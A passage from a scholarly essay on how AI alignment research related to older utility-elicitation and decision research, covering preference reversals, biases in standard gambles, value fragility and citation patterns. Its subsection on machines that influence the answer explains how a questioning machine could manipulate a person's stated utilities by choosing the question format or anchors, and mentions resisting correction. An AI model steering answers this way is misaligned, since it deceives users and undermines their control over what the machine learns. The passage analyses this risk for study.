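A random sample of seven texts with no citations would therefore make a rate well above 35% unlikely, but it could not distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 1%. These seven are also not a random sample. Three come from MIRI and two from Berkeley, and some of their authors worked together, so one group's habit can be counted several times. But all seven concern learning what people value, where a citation would be most likely, so a broader sample that included texts on other alignment problems would probably have an even lower rate.

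A good estimate would require counting citations across hundreds of papers. The influential 2016 survey *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone drew on 170 papers, according to Raji and Dobbe (2024) in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. The estimate would also depend on what counts as elicitation research. Christiano and colleagues cited such research if APRIL counts, but not if the category includes only work by decision analysts and their close colleagues.

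Five papers discussed earlier came from machine learning and robotics and dealt with learning a person's goals or rewards. Akrour, Sadigh and Bıyık, with their colleagues, cited elicitation research, though Sadigh's group did so only in passing. Ramachandran and Amir did not cite the work of Chajewska, Koller or Boutilier, and Fern's group cited no utility elicitation papers. Three out of five is a higher rate than the alignment writers' none out of seven, but all three had people compare options, which makes elicitation research an obvious source. Those who inferred goals from behaviour cited it no more than the alignment writers did. Citation may therefore have depended partly on whether researchers asked people about their preferences or observed their behaviour, and not only on whether they worked in alignment.

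That explanation doesn't easily fit Christiano and colleagues, who also had people make comparisons. But they came to the subject through reinforcement learning, and most of the earlier work they cite is from that field.

Reference lists also omit personal contact, such as the Palo Alto workshop or Russell's work with Parr, which can spread an idea without a citation.

### Citations in the other direction

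Elicitation researchers had much less opportunity to cite alignment writers. Chajewska and her colleagues published their main papers in 2000, a year before Yudkowsky's first book-length text on Friendly AI. Boutilier presented the POMDP model in 2002, and Wang and Boutilier introduced their regret-based method in 2003, both before Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In 2010, a year before Dewey's formula appeared, Viappiani and Boutilier published the rule that APRIL later adapted. A lack of alignment citations in these papers would therefore be weak evidence that the researchers were uninterested in alignment.

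Later elicitation researchers had little practical reason to cite Yudkowsky. An essay about extrapolating humanity's wishes would not have helped them find a suitable rental car in fewer questions. Alignment writers who wanted a machine to ask sensible questions had more to gain from the car-rental research.

The clearest link from the elicitation side before 2016 is a 2009 paper by Regan and Boutilier that cites Ng and Russell. Russell later became a leading writer on alignment, but the cited paper was about inferring rewards from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning. Most of the alignment writers in the table also found common ground with elicitation researchers in that area.

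## What was lost, what was rebuilt and what alignment writers added

Missing citations matter little if alignment writers rediscovered the results or had no use for them. They rediscovered several methods for choosing which questions to ask. They drew least on research into how people answer questions, although training a machine on human judgements depends on those answers. By the 1980s, psychologists and decision analysts had found that the same person often answers equivalent questions differently, and that the differences follow a pattern.

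### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

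Someone with a utility function should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 (73%) put the higher price on the riskier bet every time they chose the safer one. Students rarely chose the riskier bet and put the higher price on the safer one.

Carelessness doesn't explain these reversals. In another experiment, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They chose between the bets and priced them three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the final round. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. Reversals in the expected direction made up 32% of the final responses, and reversals in the other direction made up 5%. Random slips would have produced roughly equal numbers of each. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic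 report the same behaviour among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Their explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people give more weight to the odds and the possible losses.

A transcript of an interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how a person can lose points this way. A student chose a nearly certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points on all three occasions, yet his final prices were 400 for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 men about their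 inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this money pump, while two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

These findings are a problem for most of the programs described so far, which treat mistakes as random. More answers bring an estimate closer to the truth if the errors are random, but if they are systematic, more answers only reduce the uncertainty around a biased estimate. APRIL learned from comparisons and Daniel's grasping robot learned from numerical ratings, so the same expert might have taught them different reward functions. Lichtenstein and Slovic had warned that utilities inferred from prices or choices deserve suspicion.

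### Biases in the standard gamble

Standard gambles have a similar weakness. If a person is indifferent between a sure outcome S and a gamble that gives G with probability p and L otherwise, then

u(S) = p · u(G) + (1 − p) · u(L).

An analyst can fix any three of S, G, L and p and ask the person for the fourth. *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) compared the two most common versions, asking for the sure amount S (certainty equivalence) and asking for the probability p (probability equivalence). In theory, both methods produce the same utility function.

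A re-examination of 28 published utility functions found that people's attitude to risk varied with the question they were asked. When outcomes were below their target, people sought risk in 16 of the 17 functions from studies that asked for sure amounts, but avoided it in 9 of the 11 from studies that asked for probabilities. The studies had different participants, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* reports four experiments in which the same people answered both types of question, and their answers were seriously inconsistent in all four.

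The published version of the 1981 paper, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, lists four further influences on the answers: the probabilities and amounts in the gamble, whether it mixes gains with losses, whether the person takes on a risk or passes one to someone else, and the wording.

Suppose a woman says that $400 for certain is as good to her as a 50% chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1, her answer gives $400 a utility of 0.5. When she is then asked what chance of $1,000 would be as good as a sure $400, she should say 50%, but she says 70%, which implies a utility of 0.7. One explanation is that she now thinks of the $400 as already hers, so the gamble looks like risking a loss of $400 to gain another $600, and she wants better odds because losses matter more to her than gains.

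Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, of expected utility, proposed a way to correct such answers. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people actually choose between gambles. Kahneman and Tversky estimated that people typically weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain and treat probabilities as if they were different numbers. Let w⁺(p) be the weight a person gives to probability p of a gain, and w⁻(p) the weight for a loss. The woman's second answer then implies

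u = w⁺(p) / [ w⁺(p) + 2.25 · w⁻(1 − p) ].

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a 70% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.53 and a 30% chance of a loss gets 0.33, so the corrected utility of $400 is 0.42. The gamble in her first answer involved only gains, so the corrected utility there is the weight of a 50% chance of a gain. That is also 0.42, so her two answers now agree.

The correction also removed the discrepancy between the two methods in an experiment with 48 people. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended the correction for cases where the analyst can't go through the inconsistencies with the person the way Lichtenstein and Slovic did in their interviews.

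A later test, reported in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), was less encouraging. In sessions at least a week apart, 65 economics students valued two states of poor health by five methods. The median student would give up 24 years in the milder state for a gamble between full health and death only if the chance of full health was at least 68%, which implies a utility of 0.68. When students compared two gambles in another session, the median student judged a 17% chance of full health to be as good as a 35% chance of the milder state, which implies a utility for that state of only 0.17 / 0.35, or about 0.49.

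Of the ten possible pairs among the five methods, six to nine differed significantly under expected utility theory, depending on the health state and its duration. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates reduced this to between four and seven, and using estimates fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to between one and four. The correction helps, but estimates from one group don't transfer reliably to another.

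*Lottery Equivalents* proposed a simpler remedy, which was to compare gambles with other gambles rather than with sure outcomes, because certainty seems to have a special appeal. In the 2005 study, the two methods that did this gave similar results without any correction, at least when the researchers assumed that each extra year of life was worth the same. Elicitation programs could easily have adopted this idea, since they already asked yes-or-no questions about gambles.

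### Preferences made on the spot

All these corrections depend on the person having a true utility function underneath the biased answers. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, questioned whether a person has a preference at all if different methods of asking put the same options in different orders. On Slovic's view, people often construct preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already had. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued in 1999 that measuring preferences is therefore more like architecture than archaeology. They proposed a "building code", a set of guidelines for helping people construct their preferences well.

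Some constructed preferences don't last. In two experiments by Simon and colleagues (2008), people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but the shifts had disappeared after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in the other. People can be consistent about serious matters, though. According to *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, people's direct assessments of air pollution policies, which traded off costs, illness and deaths, were fairly stable over two weeks. This stability is reassuring, but people could give the same biased answer twice.

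Even the older AI researchers had made little use of this work. Chajewska's program avoided questions close to a woman's point of indifference. Braziunas and Boutilier acknowledged that wording and order affect answers, but their simulated users had none of these biases. Someone who read only these papers would have learned much more about choosing questions than about interpreting the answers.

### Alignment research meets the same trouble

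Alignment writers knew in general terms that people are inconsistent. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes this as the best-known objection to representing human values as a utility function, but far from the most serious one. Its examples include a test in which children see a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and get whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who took their behaviour at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

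In the same year Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built such mistakes into a method for inferring preferences, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program considers that a person may have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and infers these failings together with the person's preferences. To model temptation, it uses hyperbolic discounting, under which the value of a reward u at a delay of d is

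u / (1 + kd),

where a larger k means greater impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. At home, the doughnut is four minutes away and the café six, so they are worth 1.2 and about 1.4, and the person sets out for the café. The route passes the doughnut shop. At its door the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, still two minutes away, only 3.3, so the person buys a doughnut.

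A program that assumes consistent planning would infer that this person prefers doughnuts. The program by Evans and colleagues can instead infer that they wanted the café but gave in to temptation, especially if they take a longer route that avoids the shop on other days. People who saw the same kinds of choices also explained them by temptation or ignorance.

This works because the researchers told the program which failings to look for. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that some such assumption is unavoidable, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for everything about how the person turns rewards into actions, including biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

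π = p(R),

and has to infer both R and p. If someone always takes cake, they may like cake and choose well. They may equally hate cake and always choose the worst option, or they may not care and take it by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't help either. Explanations like these three are about as simple as any that fit, whereas an accurate account of human biases is likely to be more complicated. The observer therefore has to assume something about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

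Decision analysts had been making such assumptions for years. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker assumed that people would want to follow expected utility theory, so they treated loss aversion as an error to remove. Someone who thinks losses really do matter more than equal gains could object. Lichtenstein and Slovic instead explained to people how their answers were inconsistent and let them decide which to change. The proof applies to both approaches, because what people say in an interview is also behaviour. But trusting people's considered answers is a more modest assumption than trusting whatever they do. Alignment writers couldn't have found the theorem in the older research, but they could have found worked examples of the assumptions it requires.

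Two papers from 2025 draw different conclusions from human inconsistency. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are good at agreeing on rules for rational choice but bad at following them, so developers should align machines with explicit rules instead of observed behaviour. One such rule is transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The paper draws openly on preference elicitation and recommends a procedure that infers the third preference from the first two instead of asking about it.

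This guarantees a consistent ranking, but the ranking may be wrong. The student with the two bets preferred the safer bet to the riskier one. His prices imply that he also preferred the riskier bet to 500 points, and 500 points to the safer bet. After asking about any two of these comparisons, the program would infer the opposite of his preference in the third, so his ranking would depend on the order of the questions.

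Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, want machines to represent the shortcuts people take. When people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, some consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. Others count how many features favour each patient. A weighted sum of the original numbers can't express the first shortcut, because it gives four dependents four times the credit of one. Their model first learns how a person simplifies each feature and then combines the results. It predicted choices at least as accurately as earlier models and was easier to interpret.

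The two papers disagree about what a shortcut means. If ignoring the number of dependents reflects a belief that patients with and without families deserve equal treatment, a machine should copy it. If it only saves effort, copying it would deny someone a kidney for no good reason. Axioms and accurate predictions can't settle why a person uses the shortcut, but asking the person might. Cousins and colleagues cite later work by Lichtenstein and Slovic, so by 2025 this part of the older research was reaching alignment papers.

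### A ledger of methods

The methods for choosing questions fared better than the research on answers. The table covers the alignment work described in earlier sections, so "unused" means that none of that work relied on the method.

| Older method | Outcome | Later form |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions by their value to the decision | Rebuilt | Implicit in Dewey's 2011 formula; computed directly by REVOIR in 2026 |
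| Stopping when no question is worth asking | Partly rebuilt | In REVOIR and the off-switch game, but not in bulk collection for RLHF |
| Minimax regret | Unused | Zilberstein and colleagues tested an adapted version only as a rival method |
| Factored utilities | Partly rebuilt | AssistanceZero adds up rewards block by block, without the older methods for questioning people about interacting attributes |
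| Priors from other people's utilities | Partly rebuilt | REVOIR learns from examples of other users; ordinary RLHF pools everyone's answers |

Minimax regret is the most surprising omission from alignment writing, because its users wanted a guarantee against rare but serious mistakes, as many alignment writers do. But the programs that used it needed an explicit set of possible utility functions, which a large neural network doesn't provide. Alignment writers could rederive the value of information more easily because it follows directly from expected utility theory, which both communities already used.

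### Machines that influence the answer

Alignment writers also raised problems that elicitation researchers never had to solve. One is that a machine may have a reason to manipulate the person it questions, or to resist correction.

The behavioural research shows that a machine might manipulate someone just by choosing which question to ask. Suppose the woman in the earlier example must choose between $400 and an alternative worth 0.6 to her, and the machine gains something if she takes the $400. If it asks her for a sure amount, her answer will give $400 a utility of 0.5, and it will have to recommend the alternative. If it asks for a probability, her answer will give $400 a utility of 0.7, so it can recommend the $400 and cite her answer without telling her anything false. *Bias in Utility Assessments* reports that suggested starting values can change both the size and the direction of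 the bias, so the machine could also use those to influence her answer.

Elicitation researchers treated these effects as faults in a questionnaire, because analysts had no wish to exploit them. They considered dishonesty mainly among respondents. Boutilier suggested that users might hide their preferences from a system that seeks profit, and *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* tested whether deliberate misrepresentation could explain its results. This partly corresponds to manipulation, but the elicitation work described here has no counterpart to resistance to correction, since a program that recommends a car can't stop the customer from ignoring it.

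### Missing considerations and changing concepts

A set of possible utility functions may also omit something that matters, as Soares's machine omitted brains. The older work had partial safeguards. Chajewska and Koller's program could detect when a patient's answers fitted none of its types, and a human analyst can add an attribute when a client brings one up. But such a program can detect an omission only if the missing consideration affects the answer to one of its questions. The kidney study deals with a milder version of the problem, in which all the features are listed but the standard models have the wrong form to describe how people use them.

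A machine may also learn something that undermines the terms in which people described their values. Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that landowners controlled everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have let landowners sue every airline that flew overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A machine that had recorded only a preference for unlimited ownership couldn't reach that result, because it would have no record of why people had wanted the rule.

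Decision analysts had a partial answer in the distinction between ends and means. A landowner may care about being able to build, about noise and about privacy, and the height of the property line matters only because it affects these. If an analyst elicits utilities for the ends, a new invention changes the probabilities but not the utilities. An aeroplane at 10,000 metres, for example, hardly affects any of the three ends. This works as long as the ends keep their meaning. If a machine's new understanding of the world casts doubt on what "privacy" or "a person" refers to, the elicited utilities no longer refer to anything definite, and the elicitation programs had no procedure for translating them.

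### Values nobody can yet report

Yudkowsky wanted a machine to act on what people would want if they knew more and had grown up further together. Nobody can answer a standard gamble on behalf of that future self. The closest counterpart in elicitation research is the work on constructed preferences, because Payne and colleagues also thought a preference might not exist until someone had helped the person form it.

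Payne and colleagues' approach suits a patient who has never thought about a rare illness and needs an hour of careful questions to work out what matters. The patient stays in charge because they can reject the result. Yudkowsky's machine would have to predict the outcome of decades of reflection, and the present person might not understand the conclusion well enough to reject it. The machine would also have to decide which influences on those decades count as learning and which as distortion. Payne and colleagues faced a small version of that question whenever they chose how to word an interview, and their guidelines are at least a tested starting point for values that people can form within an hour.

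## Competing explanations of the separation

By 2001, when Yudkowsky's first book-length text on Friendly AI appeared, alignment writers could already use Payne's guidelines for constructing preferences, Chajewska's prenatal testing program, and Ng and Russell's algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. Most of these writers took up only inverse reinforcement learning. An explanation of the separation has to account for that choice as well as the missing citations.

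None of the alignment writers discussed so far explained why they left out elicitation research. The closest thing to a reason is the "Not really" reply on LessWrong, which was about preference learning. Any explanation is therefore an inference. But the competing explanations imply different patterns of who cited whom, and when, so the reference lists can provide evidence for or against them.

### Two groups that rarely met

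The simplest explanation is that alignment writers and elicitation researchers had little contact. They published in different places, had different training and used different words for the same things. If that was the cause, early alignment writers would probably have overlooked plenty of other academic work too, and would have found most of the work they did cite through people or books that both groups knew.

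Early alignment writers left out other academic work too. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, listed research that overlaps with Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong. The essays had few citations, and Yudkowsky preferred to work out much of philosophy alone. In one example, from decision theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had proposed in 2003 that an agent should draw a diagram of causes and effects, add a node for its own decision process, and pick the decision at that node with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky published a very similar procedure in 2009 and 2010, and Muehlhauser didn't think he had seen Spohn's version. Muehlhauser also doubted that tracking down references would have been a good use of Yudkowsky's time. Among writers who shared that attitude, it is enough to explain why they didn't cite elicitation research.

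Some academic work did reach alignment writers. For more than a dozen essays on errors of judgement, Muehlhauser's list refers readers to standard works in psychology, including a 1982 volume that Slovic co-edited. One of the essays is about anchoring and adjustment, the habit of starting from a number and adjusting too little, which Lichtenstein and Slovic had blamed for people's inconsistent prices. Yudkowsky therefore knew the psychology that makes people's answers unreliable, but he wrote about it mainly to help readers think more clearly.

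Personal contact explains later reference lists less well. Russell had defined inverse reinforcement learning and co-written the textbook that several alignment writers cite, so that subject could easily have reached them. But Russell and Ng also had links to elicitation researchers, through Parr and Stanford. If personal contact were enough, Russell's group at Berkeley should have been the most likely to cite elicitation research. Instead, Muehlhauser and Helm, who worked outside the universities, had found more of the literature on preferences in 2012 than the Berkeley group cited four years later.

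A division between research topics explains the separation better than a division between institutions. Fern's group published in the same journals and conferences as elicitation researchers but didn't cite their work on utilities either. Researchers who inferred goals from behaviour seem to have read mostly work on that topic. Russell's group probably kept the same reading habits when it turned to alignment.

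The alignment community also built its own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how people interested in existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, formed a community with its own forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prizes. Most academics, meanwhile, dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

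Transformer also quotes three reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of neural networks keep reinventing existing methods. Both accounts resemble the history of utility elicitation, but they date from the 2020s and mostly concern where people publish, so they are only indirect evidence about what anyone read in 2004 or 2015.

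### Helping a customer or shaping the future

Perhaps alignment writers knew roughly what elicitation offered but thought it solved a different problem. Boutilier's programs helped a customer choose from a known list and then stopped, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a goal that a machine could safely pursue while it rewrote itself and changed the world. If this explanation is right, we would expect alignment writers to have called elicitation research irrelevant whenever it came up, and to have begun citing it once they worked on smaller problems.

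Most alignment writers before 2017 also ignored preference learning, an active branch of machine learning that did not depend on decision analysts' long interviews. Peculiarities of decision analysis therefore can't fully explain the separation.

The LessWrong reader who asked about this in January 2020 knew the work of Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz better than value learning. The reader thought the two fields were closely related, and perhaps overlapping, but had seldom seen either cite the other. Another reader replied that the fields were about basically the same thing but started from different assumptions, for instance about how soon a method had to work in practice, how much safety mattered and how hard a machine would optimise. As a result, people concerned with safety and people concerned with capabilities took little interest in each other's work.

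The reply was that these differences also separate "narrow" from "ambitious" value learning, and that preference learning is much the same as the narrow kind. People who worked on ambitious value learning might therefore ignore preference learning for the same reason they ignored narrow value learning. Another part of the reply was that science has often benefited from moving an idea into a field with different concerns.

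Christiano explains the distinction in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*. A narrow learner works out that someone wants to arrange a Tuesday appointment without inconveniencing anyone, and helps to do so. An ambitious learner would know the person's preferences about the distant future well enough to pursue them after the person's death. If humanity disappeared, it might even be able to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Christiano had the impression that safety researchers mostly thought about the ambitious version and practical researchers about the narrow one, and that most practitioners didn't consider the ambitious version a goal even in the long term. This difference would explain why the two groups rarely cited each other.

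Christiano thought that safety researchers had dismissed narrow value learning too quickly. A machine might learn, for example, that its users want to stay in effective control of it, without settling what they want for the distant future. It could keep asking them questions as circumstances changed, and help them avoid mistakes while they worked out their deeper values for themselves. If this is right, even very powerful machines would always have more questions to ask, so methods for choosing questions would matter for them too.

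Different aims don't explain the pattern of citations, although there is direct testimony that the two groups had different aims and that this affected what they found interesting. MIRI's writers cited inverse reinforcement learning even though researchers had developed it for tasks as narrow as driving a car. By 2016 the Berkeley group's examples were narrow too. In their paperclip game, a robot makes a single decision while unsure of a single number. It is hard to think of a problem closer to utility elicitation, but the paper that presents the game cites no research on it.

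A related explanation is that alignment writers expected others to do the work. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten fields on how much they would help to prevent human extinction. Preference learning tied for the lowest score, 1 out of 10. Critch thought it would never lack attention because he expected companies to use it, mainly to model consumers in order to sell products and advertisements. Its neglect score fell from 5 out of 10 for 2015 to 1 for 2020, with a forecast of 0 for 2030.

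This is a reason to avoid working on preference learning, but hardly a reason to avoid reading about it, and Critch gave it 4 out of 10 for educational value. The low score was also not typical of alignment writers. Critch thought alignment research did little to prevent extinction, because it usually concerns one person and one machine, while the main dangers come from interactions among many people and machines.

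### If one mistake could ruin everything

Another possibility is that alignment writers thought the stakes were too high for elicitation methods. A customer who gets the second-best car loses little, but a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong idea of what people value might leave them with nothing they care about.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argued that leaving out a single human value could be disastrous. A machine that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another machine might understand which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It would fill the future with the feeling of having made a discovery or found the perfect lover, without any real discoveries or lovers. Yudkowsky didn't claim that every omission would be so disastrous,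 only that more than one would be.

This is a claim about the shape of the utility function. Suppose that people care about ten aspects of the future, each of which can reach any level from 0 to 1. If their utility function is additive with equal weights, a machine that perfects nine aspects and leaves the tenth at zero achieves a utility of 0.9. If the ten levels are multiplied together instead,

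u = v₁ · v₂ · … · v₁₀,

the same machine achieves nothing. Elicitation researchers had no difficulty representing this. Keeney and Raiffa's book covers utility functions in which attributes multiply as well as those in which they add.

Fragility also depends on how hard the machine optimises. Two slightly different utility functions will usually lead to the same decision about ordinary questions, such as whether to cure a disease, but to different decisions when a machine can search through futures nobody has imagined and pick the most extreme.

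Fragile values don't rule out a method that settles for a nearly optimal result, because a small error in describing what people value is different from a small loss of value. The machine in the example has nine tenths of the description right and loses everything. After 80 questions, the car-rental program could still lose its customer up to 2% of the best achievable utility, which may sound like far too much when the future of humanity is at stake. But a program that guaranteed a loss of no more than 2% would have to reject that machine's plan, provided the multiplied function was among those it considered possible. Minimax regret was designed to guard against bad outcomes of this kind, so high stakes are a reason for alignment writers to study it. This is an inference from how regret works, since Boutilier's group didn't apply their guarantee to superintelligent machines.

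As with Soares's question about brains, the guarantee fails if the true utility function isn't in the set. Enlarging the set creates a different problem. If any of a million features might be essential, every plan the machine can generate will probably neglect at least one of them. Every plan then has a maximum regret close to 1, so the criterion no longer distinguishes good plans from terrible ones. Robust methods can help only if the machine already has some information about which features are likely to matter, and getting that information is the hard part of the alignment problem.

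Alignment writers therefore had good grounds for finding these methods insufficient, but that doesn't explain why they didn't cite them. If high stakes were the reason, they should have been equally dismissive of inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't protect against omitting a value and, in its usual forms, doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case. But Soares cited it and explained where it fell short. High stakes should also have made minimax regret particularly interesting to alignment writers, yet they hardly ever used it. High stakes might have led them to reject elicitation research after reading it, but there is little sign that they read it.

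### Methods that did not suit neural networks

Elicitation programs needed a list of attributes and an explicit set of possible utility functions, and neural networks work without either. If this explains why alignment writers rarely cited elicitation research, those writing before neural networks became dominant should have cited it more often.

The impracticality of utility elicitation for large neural networks can't explain the separation before about 2016. Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004, and Dewey's 2011 formula describes an agent that no real computer could run, so neither Yudkowsky nor Dewey can have avoided elicitation for that reason.

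This explanation fits later work better. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, but they used a crude substitute. Many researchers had also come to distrust designs that relied on hand-picked features. For example, *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a response to a detailed proposal for learning human values, objects that the proposal is mostly a list of "human-designed features" and suggests leaving more of the problem to "big models and computing power". Someone with that outlook would see little use in Keeney and Raiffa's interviews.

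The cost of gathering preferences could make elicitation research either more or less attractive. A comment on the LessWrong post *Inferring utility functions* describes gathering people's preferences as the expensive part of learning a reward in practice. Where that is true, researchers should want to learn as much as possible from each question, which gives them more reason to use elicitation research. But the comparisons in the 2017 experiments cost less than a cent each. Cost therefore explains why some researchers used simple questions, but not why the whole field did.

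The technical obstacle wasn't permanent either. REVOIR uses a language model to estimate the value of each question, so in this case larger models made the old calculation easier. Even if a method doesn't scale, a writer can still cite it to explain why.

### Forgetting old papers

Perhaps alignment writers forgot older work, as most machine learning researchers do. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of 71,500 papers on natural language processing, calls this "citational amnesia", a tendency not to cite enough good and relevant work that is more than a few years old.

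Machine learning researchers do cite newer work than they used to. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 papers from 15 fields and found that the average age of a reference in the AI fields fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) examined about 240 million papers from 1980 to 2023 and found a smaller change. In natural language processing, the age of citations had fallen by 12.8% from its peak, and in machine learning it had fallen by 5.5%.

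The average age of cited works can fall without researchers neglecting older work. Suppose a paper cites five works that are 20 years old and five that are 4 years old. Their average age is 12. If a later paper cites the same number of each and adds ten more that are 4 years old, the average falls to 8, even though it cites just as many older works. Nguyen and Eger favour this sort of explanation, arguing that the field is producing new knowledge faster. But Wahle and colleagues found that growth in the number of papers did not directly drive the trend.

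Age can't explain why alignment writers rarely cited research on utility elicitation. Chajewska's paper on prenatal testing and Ng and Russell's on inverse reinforcement learning both came out in 2000, yet five of the seven texts in the table of reference lists cite Ng and Russell and none cites Chajewska. In 2013, halfway through the period those texts cover, both papers were 13 years old, about the average age of a reference in AI. Alignment writers also cited much older work, including Wald from 1939 and Good from 1965.

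Forgetting may matter more for recent papers. A researcher who joined the field in 2022 and read mainly work from the previous seven years would have come across the 2017 paper on human comparisons but not APRIL or the 2010 paper that supplied APRIL's rule for choosing questions. Each new group of papers that omits these older sources makes them harder for later researchers to find.

### What two recent reviews found

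In their review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers that cite four influential papers on value alignment, including the 2017 paper on human comparisons by Christiano and colleagues. They kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Of these, 79% didn't say what they meant by values, 82% treated preferences as a substitute for values and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. In another version of the abstract, Ahmed and colleagues write that the disciplines outside computer science that study human values "are seldom consulted in AI alignment".

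These percentages are approximate. Two people read each paper and agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Much of that agreement could have been luck, because most papers fell into the same category. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, theirs was only 0.22. The choice of papers also affects the result, because most of the four starting papers concern training from human feedback, which means maximising a reward that a model has learned from preferences. Papers that build on them were therefore likely to use both preferences and utility maximisation, as Smart and colleagues partly acknowledge.

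Alignment research has borrowed heavily from the theory behind utility elicitation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the habit of defining values as preferences to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, which decision analysts also started from. Alignment researchers adopted the idea that people have utilities but made little use of the research on how to ask about them.

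Smart and colleagues think the field relies too much on economic theory, and recommend anthropology, philosophy and sociology instead. They object that utility theory assumes people have fixed preferences that exist before anyone measures them. But Slovic made much the same objection in 1995, after decades of trying to measure preferences. Decision research contains some of the best evidence against the assumptions Smart and colleagues criticise, so a reader who avoided it for being too close to economics would miss that evidence.

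The review also found researchers replacing human judges with language models, on the grounds that people are unreliable, expensive or slow. Chajewska and colleagues had responded to similar difficulties by asking people fewer and better questions.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers found by searching a database of academic publications up to November 2023. It lists 12 other disciplines that contributed and gives examples of each, including five from philosophy, four from psychology, and others from economics, game theory, neuroscience and law. Decision analysis and operations research don't appear. About a quarter of the 172 papers cite Bostrom.

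This review used a different sample and found more contact with other disciplines, so alignment researchers do consult some outside work. It is weaker evidence about decision analysis in particular, because the search covered only papers that the database classed as computer science and the list gives examples rather than a full count. But one passage suggests that the older research is still missing. McKinlay and colleagues report that people struggle to state their preferences, put numbers on them and compare enough situations. The earliest source they cite for this is from 2011, forty years after Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiments.

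According to the same review, the main obstacle to working across disciplines is translation. Scholars in the humanities, for example, can find it hard to express moral concerns in a form that engineers can use. This can't be why alignment researchers neglected elicitation, because Boutilier and Chajewska had already turned their ideas into formulas and working programs and published them at AI conferences. Terminology may have been more of a barrier. McKinlay and colleagues found that alignment papers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and someone searching for work on "value learning" would probably not think to type "utility elicitation".

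### How the reasons changed over time

No single explanation fits the whole period. The table lists the best-fitting explanation for each stage up to 2023, the evidence for it, and the step in the reasoning that is still a guess.

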